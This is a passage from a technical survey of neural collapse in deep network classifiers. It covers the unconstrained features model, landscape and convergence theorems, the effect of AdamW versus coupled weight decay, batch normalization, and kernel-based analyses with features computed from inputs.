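In the square, opposite classes are far apart, but neighboring ones are too close. The perpendicular vectors separate the classes equally, but they share a component, their mean, which makes W and H larger without changing any probability. The losses of the three arrangements are much closer to each other than to the loss with no features, so most of the gain in this example comes from separating the classes at all, and a smaller part from separating them in the ideal way.

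Raising both penalties to 0.02 makes c equal 0.2 and reduces the margin to ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The correct class then has a probability of only 0.4, but the four classes still form a regular tetrahedron. At 0.025, c reaches 0.25 and the features shrink to zero. Weakening the penalties increases the margin slowly. Making them a thousand times weaker than in the original example raises it only from 4.57 to 11.5.

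More data has the same effect as stronger penalties. With both penalties still at 0.001, the features would vanish at 62,500 examples per class. This is an artifact of the objective, which averages the loss over examples but sums the penalty on their features, whereas the layer-peeled model averages both.

### The published theorems

The theorem by Fang and colleagues covers the version that limits size instead of penalizing it. If the classes are balanced and d ≥ K−1, every global minimizer for cross-entropy has collapsed features that form a simplex, and each feature vector is a fixed positive multiple of its classifier row. There is no threshold, because a limit on size, unlike a penalty, gives no reason to shrink toward zero.

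Zhu and colleagues proved their theorem for the penalized objective, which includes a bias vector with its own penalty λ_b. The theorem assumes balanced classes and d ≥ K in the main text, but its restatement in the appendix has d > K. Every global minimizer satisfies NC1 to NC3, with h_{k,i} and w_k related as above. The entries of the bias are all equal, and they are zero if λ_b is positive.

The theorem states no upper limit on the penalties, and *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes it as holding whatever the penalties are. Step 4 shows that the theorem requires c < 1/K, since otherwise the minimizer is zero and has no angles. A criterion from Zhu and colleagues confirms this. They show that a stationary point is a global minimum if the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits has no singular value above √(λ_W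 λ_H). At W = H = 0 the largest singular value is 1/(K√n), which is 0.025 in the example, exactly the penalty at which the features vanish. The missing limit matters little in practice, because a network with such strong penalties would learn nothing.

Zhou and colleagues do state the threshold in their own theorem, which concerns the mean squared error. For balanced classes and any d, they prove that W and H are zero unless λ_W λ_H < 1/(NK). Since N = nK, this is again c < 1/K. Below the threshold, every global minimizer satisfies NC1 and NC3. Whether it satisfies NC2 depends on the dimension and on the bias:

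- If d = K−1, the class means form a simplex.
- If d ≥ K, they form a simplex as long as λ_b ≤ Kc/(1 − Kc). With a stronger penalty on the bias, their cosines lie above −1/(K−1), and they approach perpendicular vectors as the penalty grows without limit.
- If d < K−1, they form the best approximation to a simplex that d dimensions allow. In general, the means then have unequal lengths and are not as far apart as possible.

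The role of the bias is easiest to see in the convex problem. For the squared error, its solution has the same singular vectors as the matrix of targets, Y, and subtracts the same amount from each singular value. All K singular values of Y are equal, so without a bias the solution is Z = (1 − Kc)Y, and the classes are perpendicular. A free bias can fit the average target, 1/K, leaving W and H to fit the centered target, which has the pattern I − 11ᵀ/K and so gives a simplex. Cross-entropy gives a simplex even without a bias, because softmax does not depend on the average logit.

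In the four-class example with a free bias, the squared error gives a score of 0.97 for the correct class and 0.01 for each wrong one. These equal the softmax probabilities under cross-entropy. The two match exactly for any K and any c below the threshold, because for both losses the gradient with respect to the logits is the prediction minus the target, divided by N, and at the minimum the penalties fix the size of this gradient.

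The two losses give different results when d is too small. Zhou and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different feature dimensions d. Under the squared error, networks with d below K−1 fit the training data worse and did worse on test images, while under cross-entropy the dimension made little difference.

If the final classifier is always a simplex, there should be no need to learn it. Zhu and colleagues tested this by fixing W as a simplex throughout training. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks still collapsed and were as accurate as networks with a trained classifier. Separately, they found that reducing the feature dimension to K did not hurt accuracy and cut a ResNet18's memory use by 20.7%. The results show that a simplex classifier is good enough, but not that it is better than other fixed classifiers. Other researchers had already used a fixed classifier made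 of perpendicular vectors, which are nearly a simplex when there are many classes.

### Which assumption produces which property

NC1 comes from letting the features vary freely and penalizing them. If only the classifier W is penalized, cross-entropy has no minimum, because enlarging the features and shrinking W always lowers the objective further. Zhou and colleagues point out the same behavior in an earlier squared-error model, where the classifier shrinks to zero while the features grow without bound.

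NC3 comes from squaring the entries of both W and H in the penalty. Rotating the features does not change the sum of squares, so the penalty is the same in every direction, and the features and the classifier can align with each other. With another power, the penalty on a feature vector would depend on its direction relative to the coordinate axes. This fits the finding by Fang and colleagues that only the square gives neural collapse.

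NC2 requires the most assumptions. The classes must be equal in size, because step 3 relies on their being interchangeable, and the features need at least K−1 dimensions. The average logit must also be free, either because the loss doesn't depend on it or because a bias absorbs it. If the class sizes are unequal, step 3 fails and the class means no longer form a simplex, but the direct argument for NC1 still holds.

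The exact form of the loss matters less. Fang and colleagues prove that the supervised contrastive loss, which compares the features of examples with each other and uses no classifier, also has the simplex as its only minimum. They extend the result to a family of losses built on softmax probabilities, some of them nonconvex, if the limits on W and H are large enough. The simplex seems to result mainly from the symmetry between classes.

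### What the model leaves out

The objective does not include the inputs, so randomly shuffling the labels of the training images would leave the model's minimum unchanged, up to the order of the examples. At this minimum, cats are also as far from dogs as from trucks. Fang and colleagues reply that the data enter indirectly, through the constant that limits the size of the features. But a single constant can only change the size of the simplex and cannot bring similar classes closer together. The model also cannot account for the small variation within classes from which Yang and colleagues recovered the original CIFAR-10 labels.

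The model also leaves out the architecture, so it gives the same result for every network with the same d. Zhu and colleagues see a tension here that they leave unresolved. Very deep networks are easier to train when each layer roughly preserves the distances between its inputs, which is part of the idea behind residual networks such as ResNet, but collapse maps thousands of different images to one point.

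The model cannot explain accuracy on new data either, because its features exist only for the training examples. Mixon and colleagues write that it has "no hope of generalizing". Collapsed networks can differ in test accuracy, so Zhu and colleagues conclude that explaining generalization will require studying the layers that the model removes.

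## Does gradient descent reach the collapsed solution?

In the unconstrained features model, the collapsed simplex has the lowest penalized loss. But gradient descent uses only the local slope, and it stops wherever that slope is zero. In the four-class example from the previous section, the gradient is exactly zero at the square with the best scale, so descent that starts there never leaves, although the tetrahedron has a lower loss. Whether training ends in collapse therefore depends on what kind of stationary point the square is, and on whether the other stationary points are of the same kind.

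### Every other stationary point is a saddle

If the classes are balanced and d > K, the square and all other stationary points except the global minimum are strict saddles, by the theorem of Zhu and colleagues from the first section. They prove this by looking for a way to decrease the loss along a direction of feature space that the classifier does not use.

Let G be the gradient of the average loss with respect to the logits. By the criterion in the previous section, a stationary point is a global minimum if no singular value of G exceeds √(λ_W λ_H). At any other stationary point, G must have a larger singular value σ, with singular vectors u (one entry per class) and v (one entry per example). Since d > K, there is a unit vector q with Wq = 0. At a stationary point H = −WᵀG/λ_H, so no feature has a component along q either. Now move both matrices into the unused direction at once:

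W + εs·uqᵀ and H − (ε/s)·qvᵀ, with s = (λ_H/λ_W)^¼.

The logits change by −ε²uvᵀ, which lowers the loss by about ε²σ. The penalties rise by a smaller amount, ε²√(λ_W λ_H), so the total falls.

For the square, q is perpendicular to the plane of the four classes. The step moves one pair of opposite corners above the plane and the other pair below it, which bends the square toward a tetrahedron.

Zhu and colleagues only conjecture the result for d = K, but for cross-entropy the construction above also covers that case. Each column of G sums to zero, so at a stationary point the rows of W sum to zero. W therefore has rank at most K−1, so one direction is unused even when d = K. Zhou and colleagues analyze the corresponding landscape for the squared error.

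General theorems on strict saddles therefore imply that gradient descent from a random start almost surely ends at a collapsed solution in this model. Any other method that can escape such saddles should also end at one.

### How long a saddle can delay training

The guarantee does not bound how long gradient descent takes to reach the collapsed solution. Near a saddle, a small deviation along the unused direction grows exponentially, at rate σ − λ if both penalties equal λ.

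In the four-class example, with λ = 0.001, the rate at the starting saddle W = H = 0 is 0.025 − 0.001 = 0.024. A deviation takes about 290 units of time to grow a thousandfold, or 2,900 steps of size 0.1. At the square, σ is 0.00196, so the rate is 0.00096 and the same growth takes 72,000 steps. The rate at the square is always slightly below λ, so a penalty ten times weaker makes escape from the square about ten times slower.

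The landscape theorem also doesn't tell us which saddles the descent passes on its way. For that we need results about the path.

### Squared error and the central path

The first results on this question used the squared error, whose gradient with respect to the logits is WH − Y, where Y is the matrix of targets. Mixon and colleagues considered gradient flow without weight decay from a subspace of starting points in which W determines H. The singular vectors of W then stay fixed, and every singular value that starts above zero tends to n^¼. If K−1 of them start above zero, the result is a simplex. Kothapalli explains that when W and H start near zero, the early flow puts a large component of them into a suitable subspace. This makes collapse plausible for such starts but does not prove it.

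In *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*, Han, Papyan and Donoho (2022) instead assume that W is always the best least-squares classifier for the current features, W*(H). They call the set of states where this holds the central path. On this path, the loss depends only on H. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) describes the evidence for this simplification, which is that when practical networks train on squared error, the difference between the loss with the actual W and the loss with W*(H) is small compared with either loss.

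An invertible linear change of the features does not affect the loss on the central path, because the best classifier undoes it. Han and colleagues use this freedom to renormalize the features continually, so that the within-class covariance stays equal to the identity. The remaining object is a signal-to-noise matrix, the centered class means measured in units of within-class spread. Only its singular values ω_1, …, ω_(K−1) move. For balanced classes and a free bias, the loss works out as

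½ Σ_j 1/(K + ω_j²).

If the class means follow the gradient of this loss while the covariance stays fixed, then, up to a constant factor in time,

dω_j/dt = ω_j/(K + ω_j²)²,

which integrates to

K² ln ω_j + Kω_j² + ω_j⁴/4 = t + constant.

All the ω_j grow without limit, roughly as t^¼, so the spread within classes vanishes relative to the distances between them, which is NC1. The relative growth rate, 1/(K + ω_j²)², is higher for smaller ω_j, so all their ratios tend to one, which is NC2. The least-squares argument in the first section then gives NC3 and NC4. It applies exactly here because W is always the least-squares classifier.

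However, training does not follow the renormalized flow along the central path. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* proves a narrower result for a related flow, whose objective can include penalties. Along this flow, a measure of within-class variability strictly decreases until it reaches zero.

### Cross-entropy without weight decay

Without penalties, cross-entropy has no minimum. Any arrangement that separates the classes can bring it arbitrarily close to zero as W and H grow, so we can only ask in which direction they grow under gradient descent.

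Ji, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse*, answered part of this. Define the margin as the smallest lead of a correct logit over any other logit, taken over all examples. They prove that

margin ≤ (‖W‖² + ‖H‖²) / (2(K−1)√n),

with equality only for a collapsed solution with ‖W‖ = ‖H‖. Collapse thus buys the largest margin for a given size of W and H. They then show that gradient flow is related to this problem: find the smallest W and H, in total squared length, for which every correct logit leads by at least 1. Suppose the loss, summed over all examples, falls below ln 2 at some time, which implies that every example is classified correctly. Then any limit of the direction of (W, H) is the direction of a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the margin problem. A KKT point meets the first-order conditions for a constrained minimum, but it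 need not be one.

The square is their example of a KKT point that is not a minimum. With ‖W‖² = ‖H‖² = 8 and one example per class, it has a margin of 2, while a tetrahedron with the same norms has a margin of 8/3. At the square, the gradient is parallel to W and H, so a flow that starts there enlarges the square forever without changing its shape.

Ji and colleagues show that every arrangement other than the best collapsed one has a nearby arrangement of the same size with a lower loss. Citing the general theorems on saddles, they conclude that gradient flow finds only collapse. This step seems insufficiently justified, because those theorems concern stationary points at a finite distance. Here the saddle is a direction in which W and H grow without end, and the gradient that could turn them away from it shrinks exponentially as they grow. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing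 the Softmax*, likewise treat convergence to collapse as still unproved, even for balanced classes.

One part of collapse follows directly from gradient flow without penalties. WᵀW and HHᵀ change at the same rate, so their difference stays constant and becomes negligible relative to them as both grow without limit. Weight decay produced the same balance between classifier and features in the previous section.

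### Freezing the singular vectors

With P for the matrix of softmax probabilities, the flow is

dW/dt = (Y − P)Hᵀ and dH/dt = Wᵀ(Y − P).

For the squared error, WH replaces P. If WH and Y start with the same singular vectors, they keep them, and each singular value evolves independently of the others. Softmax normally destroys this structure, because exponentiating the entries of a matrix changes its singular vectors. Garrod and colleagues found a set of starting points for which softmax preserves it.

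Suppose there are four classes with one example each, and the columns of the logit matrix Z are (p, q, r, s), (q, p, s, r), (r, s, p, q) and (s, r, q, p). Every column holds the same four numbers in a different order. Softmax acts on each column separately, and reordering a column's entries reorders its outputs in the same way, so P has the same pattern as Z with different numbers. All matrices with this pattern share their singular vectors, which are, up to length, (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). The label matrix Y also has this pattern, with p = 1 and q = r = s = 0. Gradient flow therefore cannot rotate the singular vectors of W or H.

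These four vectors form a Hadamard matrix, a square matrix of ones and minus ones with perpendicular columns. The construction that Garrod and colleagues use doubles the matrix's size at each step, so it works when K is a power of two. They use the term "Hadamard initialization" for a starting point with these singular vectors. This initialization extends to balanced classes with n examples each.

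Only the singular values a_i of the logit matrix still move. The all-ones vector plays no role, because softmax ignores a constant added to all logits, which leaves K−1 values. If they are equal, the classes form a simplex. For K = 4, the square corresponds to two equal values and one zero. With W and H starting with equal singular values, and after rescaling time and the a_i, the equation for four classes is

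da_1/dt = 2a_1 (e^(−m_12) + e^(−m_13)) / (1 + e^(−m_12) + e^(−m_13) + e^(−m_23)),

where m_ij = 2(a_i + a_j), and similarly for a_2 and a_3. The three m_ij are the margins of a class over its three rivals. A value that starts at zero stays there, which is why the square can persist, so the convergence theorem assumes that all the a_i start above zero.

### Why the singular values become equal

While the a_i are small, the exponentials are close to 1 − m_ij. Keeping the leading terms gives, for any K in this family,

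da_i/dt = a_i(1 − a_i).

For two values with a_1 > a_2, it follows that

d/dt ln(a_1/a_2) = (1 − a_1) − (1 − a_2) = a_2 − a_1 < 0.

The larger value grows proportionally more slowly, so the ratio falls toward one. The effect is weak at first. With starting values of 0.02 and 0.01, the equation gives 0.131 and 0.069 at t = 2, so the ratio falls only from 2 to 1.89. The approximation breaks down soon afterwards, and as Garrod and colleagues note, the early phase alone cannot guarantee collapse.

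For four classes, the same result holds at every scale under the full equation. The growth rate of a_1 minus that of a_2 is a positive multiple of e^(−m_13) − e^(−m_23), which is negative whenever a_1 > a_2, so the gap between them shrinks. With more classes, a pair of values can temporarily move apart, so the proof needs a quantity that involves all the values.

Garrod and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. They divide the a_i by their sum and measure the divergence from K−1 equal shares to the result. It simplifies to

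ln(arithmetic mean of the a_i / geometric mean of the a_i),

which is zero when all the values are equal and positive otherwise. Let x_1, …, x_(K−1) be the margins of a class over its rivals. The time derivative of the divergence is a positive factor times the covariance between x_j and e^(−x_j). Since e^(−x) falls as x rises, this covariance is negative unless all the margins are equal, and equal margins mean equal a_i. The divergence therefore falls throughout training. Intuitively, the rivals with the smallest margins contribute most to the gradient, and the flow works hardest on those.

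The divergence falls to zero even though the flow keeps slowing down. The argument measures progress by the sum S of the a_i instead of by time. If the divergence leveled off above zero, the margins would stay unequal, and its rate of decrease with respect to S would eventually be at least some constant divided by S. Since S grows without limit, the total decrease would be infinite, which is impossible because the divergence cannot go below zero.

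### Detours on the way to collapse

The divergence can fall steadily while the squared distance between the normalized a_i and equal shares rises. Garrod and colleagues construct starting points where this happens for eight or more classes. In one run with K = 8, four values started at 1 and three at 0.001. The three small values were at first too small to matter, and the other four moved toward an unequal arrangement that gives a larger margin when only four directions are in use. The squared distance rose for most of the run, but the divergence kept falling because it also reflects the relative growth of the three small values.

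Ordinary random starts seem to avoid these detours. When W and H are close to zero, each class has a probability of about 1/K, and the flow amplifies all K−1 useful directions at the same rate, √n, so differences between directions can come only from the random start. Garrod and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian starts in the limits of small scale and large d, the logits take on the simplex pattern while they are still small. At finite d, the mismatch is on the order of 1/√d, or about 4% for d = 512.

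### What the convergence theorem covers

Garrod and colleagues describe their theorem as the first proof that gradient flow on multi-class cross-entropy converges to neural collapse. But it covers only a tiny fraction of possible initializations. A Hadamard initialization already gives all examples of a class the same features (NC1), and the matched singular values already align the classifier with those features (NC3), so only NC2 has to emerge during training. The theorem also requires the number of classes to be a power of two, which excludes the usual benchmarks with 10, 100 or 1,000 classes.

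Their simulations suggest that the equations describe ordinary starts fairly well when there are few classes. With K = d = 4 and one example per class, small random starts led to the simplex in much the same way as Hadamard starts. But the divergence oscillated for roughly the first thousand iterations, while the singular vectors were still rotating, so its steady fall depends on the Hadamard start. The agreement was worse at K = 16. By contrast, the landscape theorem by Zhu and colleagues covers almost every start and any number of balanced classes, but it requires penalties and doesn't describe the path training takes.

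Convergence is also extremely slow without penalties, because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the logits grow. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) cites a general rate of 1/log t for convergence to KKT points. At that rate, halving the remaining distance means squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million. The four-class Hadamard flow converges faster near collapse, where the differences between singular values shrink roughly like t^(−¼), but halving them still takes about 16 times as long. A network without weight decay could therefore be converging to a simplex and still be visibly short of it after any practical length of training.

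The result for singular values holds only when a single weight matrix follows the free features. Garrod and colleagues show that with more matrices, unequal singular values near zero move apart. For a network that computes its features from real inputs, *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* proves only that gradient flow converges to NC1.

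## How much depends on weight decay and the optimizer?

The landscape theorem applies to methods that minimize the penalized loss, and most results on the training path assume gradient flow. In practice, engineers often use Adam or AdamW, which rescale the gradient separately for each weight. In *Optimizer Choice Matters For The Emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared several optimizers and found that networks trained with AdamW collapse only in part. The difference comes from how AdamW applies weight decay.

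### Coupled and decoupled weight decay

Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the gradient's square, and moves the weight by −ηm/√v, where η is the learning rate. Weights with large and small gradients therefore move by similar amounts.

Coupled weight decay adds λW to the gradient before Adam computes its running averages of the gradient and its square, which is equivalent to adding a squared penalty on the weights to the loss. With decoupled weight decay, used in AdamW, Adam processes only the gradient of the loss, and a separate term −ηλW shrinks the weights directly. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) show in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that the two versions are equivalent for standard SGD but not for adaptive methods like Adam. With coupled decay, Adam also divides the decay term by √v, where v is the running average of the squared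 gradient, so weights with large gradients decay less.

### The training runs

Zhao and colleagues trained two small image networks, ResNet9 and VGG9, on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. They used SGD, Adam and Signum, each with coupled and with decoupled weight decay. Signum moves every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of the averaged gradient. They tried three learning rates, six momentum values and six strengths of decay, for a total of 3,888 runs of 200 epochs each. About 2,500 runs reached 99% training accuracy.

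For four of the optimizers, the table shows the run with the lowest NC3 among those above 99% training accuracy. SGDW is SGD with decoupled weight decay. NC0 measures how far the rows of the classifier are from summing to zero.

| Optimizer | λ | NC0 | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.05 | 0.000015 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| SGDW | 0.05 | 0.00015 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Adam | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
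| AdamW | 5 | 8.09 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

Under AdamW, the features collapsed at least as well as under the other optimizers, but the classifier did not align with the features. NC0 rose far above its starting value under AdamW but fell by more than 93% under the others. Training for 2,000 epochs instead of 200 hardly changed AdamW's NC0 and NC3.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that all the metrics reach small values only with coupled weight decay. This seems too broad, because SGDW, which decouples weight decay, did as well as SGD. The problem arises only when decoupled decay is combined with Adam's or Signum's rescaling.

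Papyan and colleagues proved that NC1 and NC2 imply NC3, but for cross-entropy their theorem assumes the classifier is the one gradient descent finds for fixed features. AdamW can find a different classifier, so the theorem does not rule out the AdamW result.

### Why the row sum matters

NC0 is the length of the sum of the K classifier rows, divided by the feature dimension d. The vectors of a simplex sum to zero, so a bounded classifier can converge to a simplex only if NC0 goes to zero. A zero sum does not guarantee a simplex, since the corners of a square centered at the origin also sum to zero.

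The gradient of the average cross-entropy with respect to W is

(1/N)(P − Y)Hᵀ,

where P again holds the softmax probabilities and Y the targets. Each column of P − Y sums to zero, and so do the rows of the gradient. This holds for any features, and therefore for any network with a linear last layer. The loss never changes s, and under SGD without momentum only weight decay does:

s ← (1 − ηλ)s.

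At a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴, each step removes 0.005% of s, so s halves in ln 2 / 0.00005 ≈ 13,900 steps. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images, that is about 35 epochs. Without weight decay, s keeps its initial value.

Momentum speeds this up if the decay is coupled, because the decay term then accumulates along with the gradient. Zhao and colleagues derive the recursion

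s_(t+1) = (1 + β − ηλ)s_t − βs_(t−1)

for momentum β. When ηλ is small, its slowest part shrinks by a fraction of about ηλ/(1−β) per step. With β = 0.9, the sum in the example halves in about 1,400 steps. Under SGDW, it still takes 13,900, whatever the momentum.

Zhao and colleagues also find that momentum affects the other metrics. They trained ResNet9 on FashionMNIST with SGD and a coupled weight decay of 0.005. Runs with momentum 0.7 and 0.9 ended at almost the same training loss, but the run with 0.9 was considerably closer to collapse. They infer that momentum promotes collapse in some way beyond making the loss fall faster. However, raising momentum from 0.7 to 0.9 triples the long-run effect of each gradient, much as tripling the learning rate would, and this could also explain the result.

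### Why sign-based updates break the argument

Without averaging, Adam's m/√v reduces to the sign of the gradient. Zhao and colleagues analyze this simplified version, SignGD, for a classifier that starts at zero. They hold the features fixed at a perfect simplex, with one example per class and d = K, and choose coordinates in which the feature matrix is a multiple of I − 11ᵀ/K.

In these coordinates, the gradient is negative on the diagonal of W and positive everywhere else. With ten classes, each column has one negative entry that exactly balances nine positive ones. Taking signs discards the sizes and leaves one −1 and nine +1s, which add up to 8, so each step lowers every entry of s by 8η.

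Decoupled decay pulls the weights back toward zero, and the two effects balance at

W = (2I − 11ᵀ)/λ.

Every diagonal entry is then 1/λ and every other entry is −1/λ. Each entry of s is −(K−2)/λ, so for more than two classes the row sum changes from zero to a fixed nonzero value.

Coupled weight decay adds its term to the loss gradient before the optimizer takes the sign, so each weight stops where the two cancel. The gradient on the diagonal is K−1 times as large as elsewhere, and the weights at the stopping point are in the same proportion, which makes the rows sum to zero. The row sum grows at first, then shrinks once the decay term is large enough to flip the signs of updates. The proof needs a learning rate that decreases on a suitable schedule, because with a fixed learning rate the weights oscillate around the stopping point.

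*Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) proves a more general theorem about AdamW with gradients computed on the full dataset. Under mild conditions on AdamW's settings, if the weights converge, they converge to a KKT point of the problem of minimizing the loss without any penalty while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. The landscape theorem concerns a different objective, so it does not predict where AdamW ends up. In the SignGD example, every weight ends at exactly −1/λ or 1/λ.

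The limits may also explain why AdamW needs much larger values of λ. At λ = 5, no weight can settle above 0.2 in size, whereas at λ = 0.0005 the limit is 2,000, far above the size of ordinary weights.

### Does the row sum affect the network?

Subtracting the average row from the SignGD classifier leaves (2/λ)(I − 11ᵀ/K), a perfect simplex aligned with the class means. The average row adds the same number to every logit, so it doesn't change the probabilities or the gradient that reaches the features. But with ten classes, it accounts for 64% of the squared length of W and lowers the cosine between W and the matrix of class means from 1 to 0.6. A squared penalty would remove the average row, because that row makes W larger without reducing the loss.

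This would explain how AdamW can produce well-collapsed features and a poor NC3 value in the same network. In the ResNet9 runs on FashionMNIST, NC0 accounts for about 73% of the variation in NC3. Recomputing NC3 after subtracting the classifier's average row from each of its rows would show how much misalignment remains in the part that affects predictions.

Whether AdamW produces neural collapse therefore depends partly on the definition. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan reported in 2025 that it does, with NC3 values of around 0.5. Zhao and colleagues reply that such values do not indicate true collapse. They are right under the original definition, which compares the class means with the uncentered classifier. But if the classifier's average row causes most of the misalignment, the disagreement has little practical importance.

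In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet9 on MNIST with a total decay of 0.0005 and moved it gradually from decoupled to coupled. NC0, NC2 and NC3 improved smoothly, while validation accuracy hardly changed. This supports the view that good accuracy does not require full collapse. The experiment is weaker as a comparison of the two kinds of decay, because decoupled decay of this strength has little effect. At a learning rate of 0.001, it would shrink the weights by less than 5% over 200 epochs.

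The same weakness affects the largest test, a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs. Adam again came closer to full collapse than AdamW, but the weight decay was at most 0.001 and the learning rate was 0.0003, so AdamW's decay removed at most 0.00003% of each weight per step. The main runs are better evidence because they include decay of up to 10 for AdamW. The contrast was less clear in preliminary runs with a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, where NC3 fell and then rose with stronger decay under both optimizers. Some of the selected runs also had training accuracy as low as 50%, well short of the terminal phase.

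The results limit the claim that collapse is universal. Zhu and colleagues had observed it with several optimizers, including SGD and Adam, and concluded that it does not depend on which one is used. The new runs are consistent with this for SGD and mostly for Adam, although Adam's NC0 remained thousands of times higher than SGD's. For AdamW, the evidence supports feature collapse but not alignment of the full classifier. This suggests that the four properties do not always emerge together, contrary to what Papyan and colleagues claimed.

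### Training without weight decay

Zhao and colleagues also trained ResNet9 on FashionMNIST using SGD without weight decay. All the runs classified the training set perfectly within 40 epochs. After 2,000 epochs, the lowest values were still about 0.2 for NC1, 0.55 for NC2 and 0.7 for NC3. With weight decay, the best SGD run reached 0.02, 0.2 and 0.13 after only 200 epochs. They conclude that weight decay is essential to see collapse within a practical training time.

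Ji and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion, attributing collapse to gradient descent and cross-entropy rather than to explicit regularization. They trained a ResNet18 without weight decay on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, and all their collapse measures fell as training went on. But they plotted time on a log(log t) scale, where a steady decline means progress slows drastically.

The two sets of results are compatible, because the proofs for unregularized gradient flow concern the direction of W and H as they grow without limit. The row sum s stays constant, but it becomes negligible relative to W. In the unconstrained features model, the logits grow roughly like log t, and W and H share this growth, so the length of W grows like √(log t). Halving the relative size of s therefore requires log t to quadruple, which would take a network that has trained for a thousand steps to a trillion.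 A zero row sum can hold in the limit even though no feasible training run would get close to it.

For the same reason, a constant NC0 does not rule out eventual collapse when the weights are unbounded. Zhao and colleagues also divided NC0 by the length of W. This made little difference with substantial weight decay, but without weight decay the normalized value no longer tracked NC1 to NC3. The row sum also cannot be why NC1 remained high in these runs, because it has no effect on the features. The shrinking gradient described in the previous section is a more likely cause.

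### Batch normalization

Theorists who treat features as free variables usually penalize the size of the features directly, while real training penalizes only weights. Batch normalization can connect the two. A batch normalization layer without biases, placed directly before the classifier, gives each feature coordinate a mean of zero and a standard deviation of |γ_j| over a batch, where γ_j is a trainable number. The average squared length of the features is then Σ_j γ_j², so weight decay on the γ_j is exactly a squared penalty on the features.

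Pan and Cao (2023), in *Towards Understanding Neural Collapse*, use this setup to study networks that are close to the minimum loss without having reached it. They assume balanced classes and λ < 1/√K, which corresponds to the threshold c < 1/K in the unconstrained features model. If the penalized loss is within ε of its minimum, then for most classes the average cosine between features of the same class is at least

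1 − O((K/λ)^(O(K)) √ε).

For most pairs of classes, the average cosine between their features exceeds −1/(K−1) by at most a similar expression with ε^(1/6) in place of √ε. Both bounds hold however the network was trained, and both tighten as λ grows.

However, the bounds are loose. The factor that multiplies ε grows exponentially with the number of classes, and halving the second bound can require a loss gap 64 times smaller. A tighter bound at larger λ also does not prove that the network collapses more.

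The experiments mostly agree with the prediction. Pan and Cao used Adam to train small fully connected networks on artificial data and VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With batch normalization, stronger weight decay generally brought the features closer to collapse, as long as the network still fit the training data. Stronger decay had an unstable or even negative effect without batch normalization. The VGG networks are an imperfect test of the theorem because their batch normalization follows convolutional layers earlier in the network.

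On a version of ImageNet with small images and 1,000 classes, a ResNet behaved as predicted, but the VGG networks did not. Stronger weight decay tightened the VGG networks' clusters but also made features of different classes more similar. Pan and Cao attribute this to the optimization process, which their bounds do not account for. They do not test the result on AdamW's row sum, because they subtract the average row from the classifier before comparing it with the features.

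## Does the result hold when features must be computed from the inputs?

Batch normalization can turn weight decay into a penalty on the size of the features, but the features still aren't free, because the same weights compute them for every training image. The inputs therefore affect which features the network can produce, how large its weights must be to produce them, and how the features change during training. Several papers have proved versions of neural collapse for features computed from inputs. They replace the assumption of free features with other assumptions, and most obtain only part of the original result.

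### What free features leave out

A network with one weight vector and two inputs shows the problem. Let the feature of an input x be h = ⟨v, x⟩, and let the inputs be the nearly identical vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). The weights v = (1, 0) give both inputs the feature 1. Giving them the features 1 and −1 requires v = (0, 10), whose squared length is 100 instead of 1. Weight decay therefore strongly favors similar features for similar inputs. The unconstrained features model does not favor them, because it penalizes the sum of h² over the inputs, which is 2 in both cases.

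*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* lists this mismatch among the criticisms of the model. The representation cost of a set of features is the smallest weight penalty at which the network can produce them. This cost depends on the inputs, so the features that minimize it may differ from those that minimize the sum of squares.

Another criticism is that free features follow a different path during training than features computed from the inputs. If features are free, the gradient of one image's loss moves only that image's features. In the example, a gradient step that raises the first feature by 1.01 also raises the second by 0.99, because both depend on v.

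Defenders of the model cite the flexibility of modern networks. Networks can collapse even when trained on random labels, which is some evidence of this flexibility. Yang and colleagues cite one such experiment, by Zhu and colleagues, to support the model's prediction that collapse does not depend on the inputs.

These experiments show that networks can be flexible enough to reach the collapsed geometry without meaningful classes. They don't show that weight decay acts on the features like a sum-of-squares penalty, or that features computed by a network follow the same path as free ones. Free features are also not the only possible explanation for the results, because some of the proofs below predict NC1 for random labels in networks that compute their features from the inputs.

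### When examples of a class move together

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a gradient step on one example changes the network's output on another. For a single output, it is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to all the weights, evaluated at the two inputs. The same definition works for the last-layer features. In the example above, the kernel is 1.01 between the first input and itself and 0.99 between the two inputs.

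Seleznova, Weitzner and colleagues (2023), in *Neural (Tangent Kernel) Collapse*, assume that the kernel of the features takes only three values: κ_d for an example with itself, κ_c for two examples of the same class, and κ_n for two examples of different classes, with κ_d > κ_c > κ_n ≥ 0. They also assume that changes in one feature coordinate do not affect the others. With free features, κ_c and κ_n would both be zero.

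For balanced classes, squared error and gradient flow without weight decay, this assumption makes the equations of training tractable. The error averaged over all examples disappears fastest, then the error of each class average, and finally the error of individual examples. Let D be the matrix of deviations h_{k,i} − μ_k, with one column per example. It obeys

dD/dt = −(κ_d − κ_c) WᵀW D.

The flow shrinks only those deviations that affect the classifier's output. If some deviation is perpendicular to every row of W, it never changes and NC1 fails.

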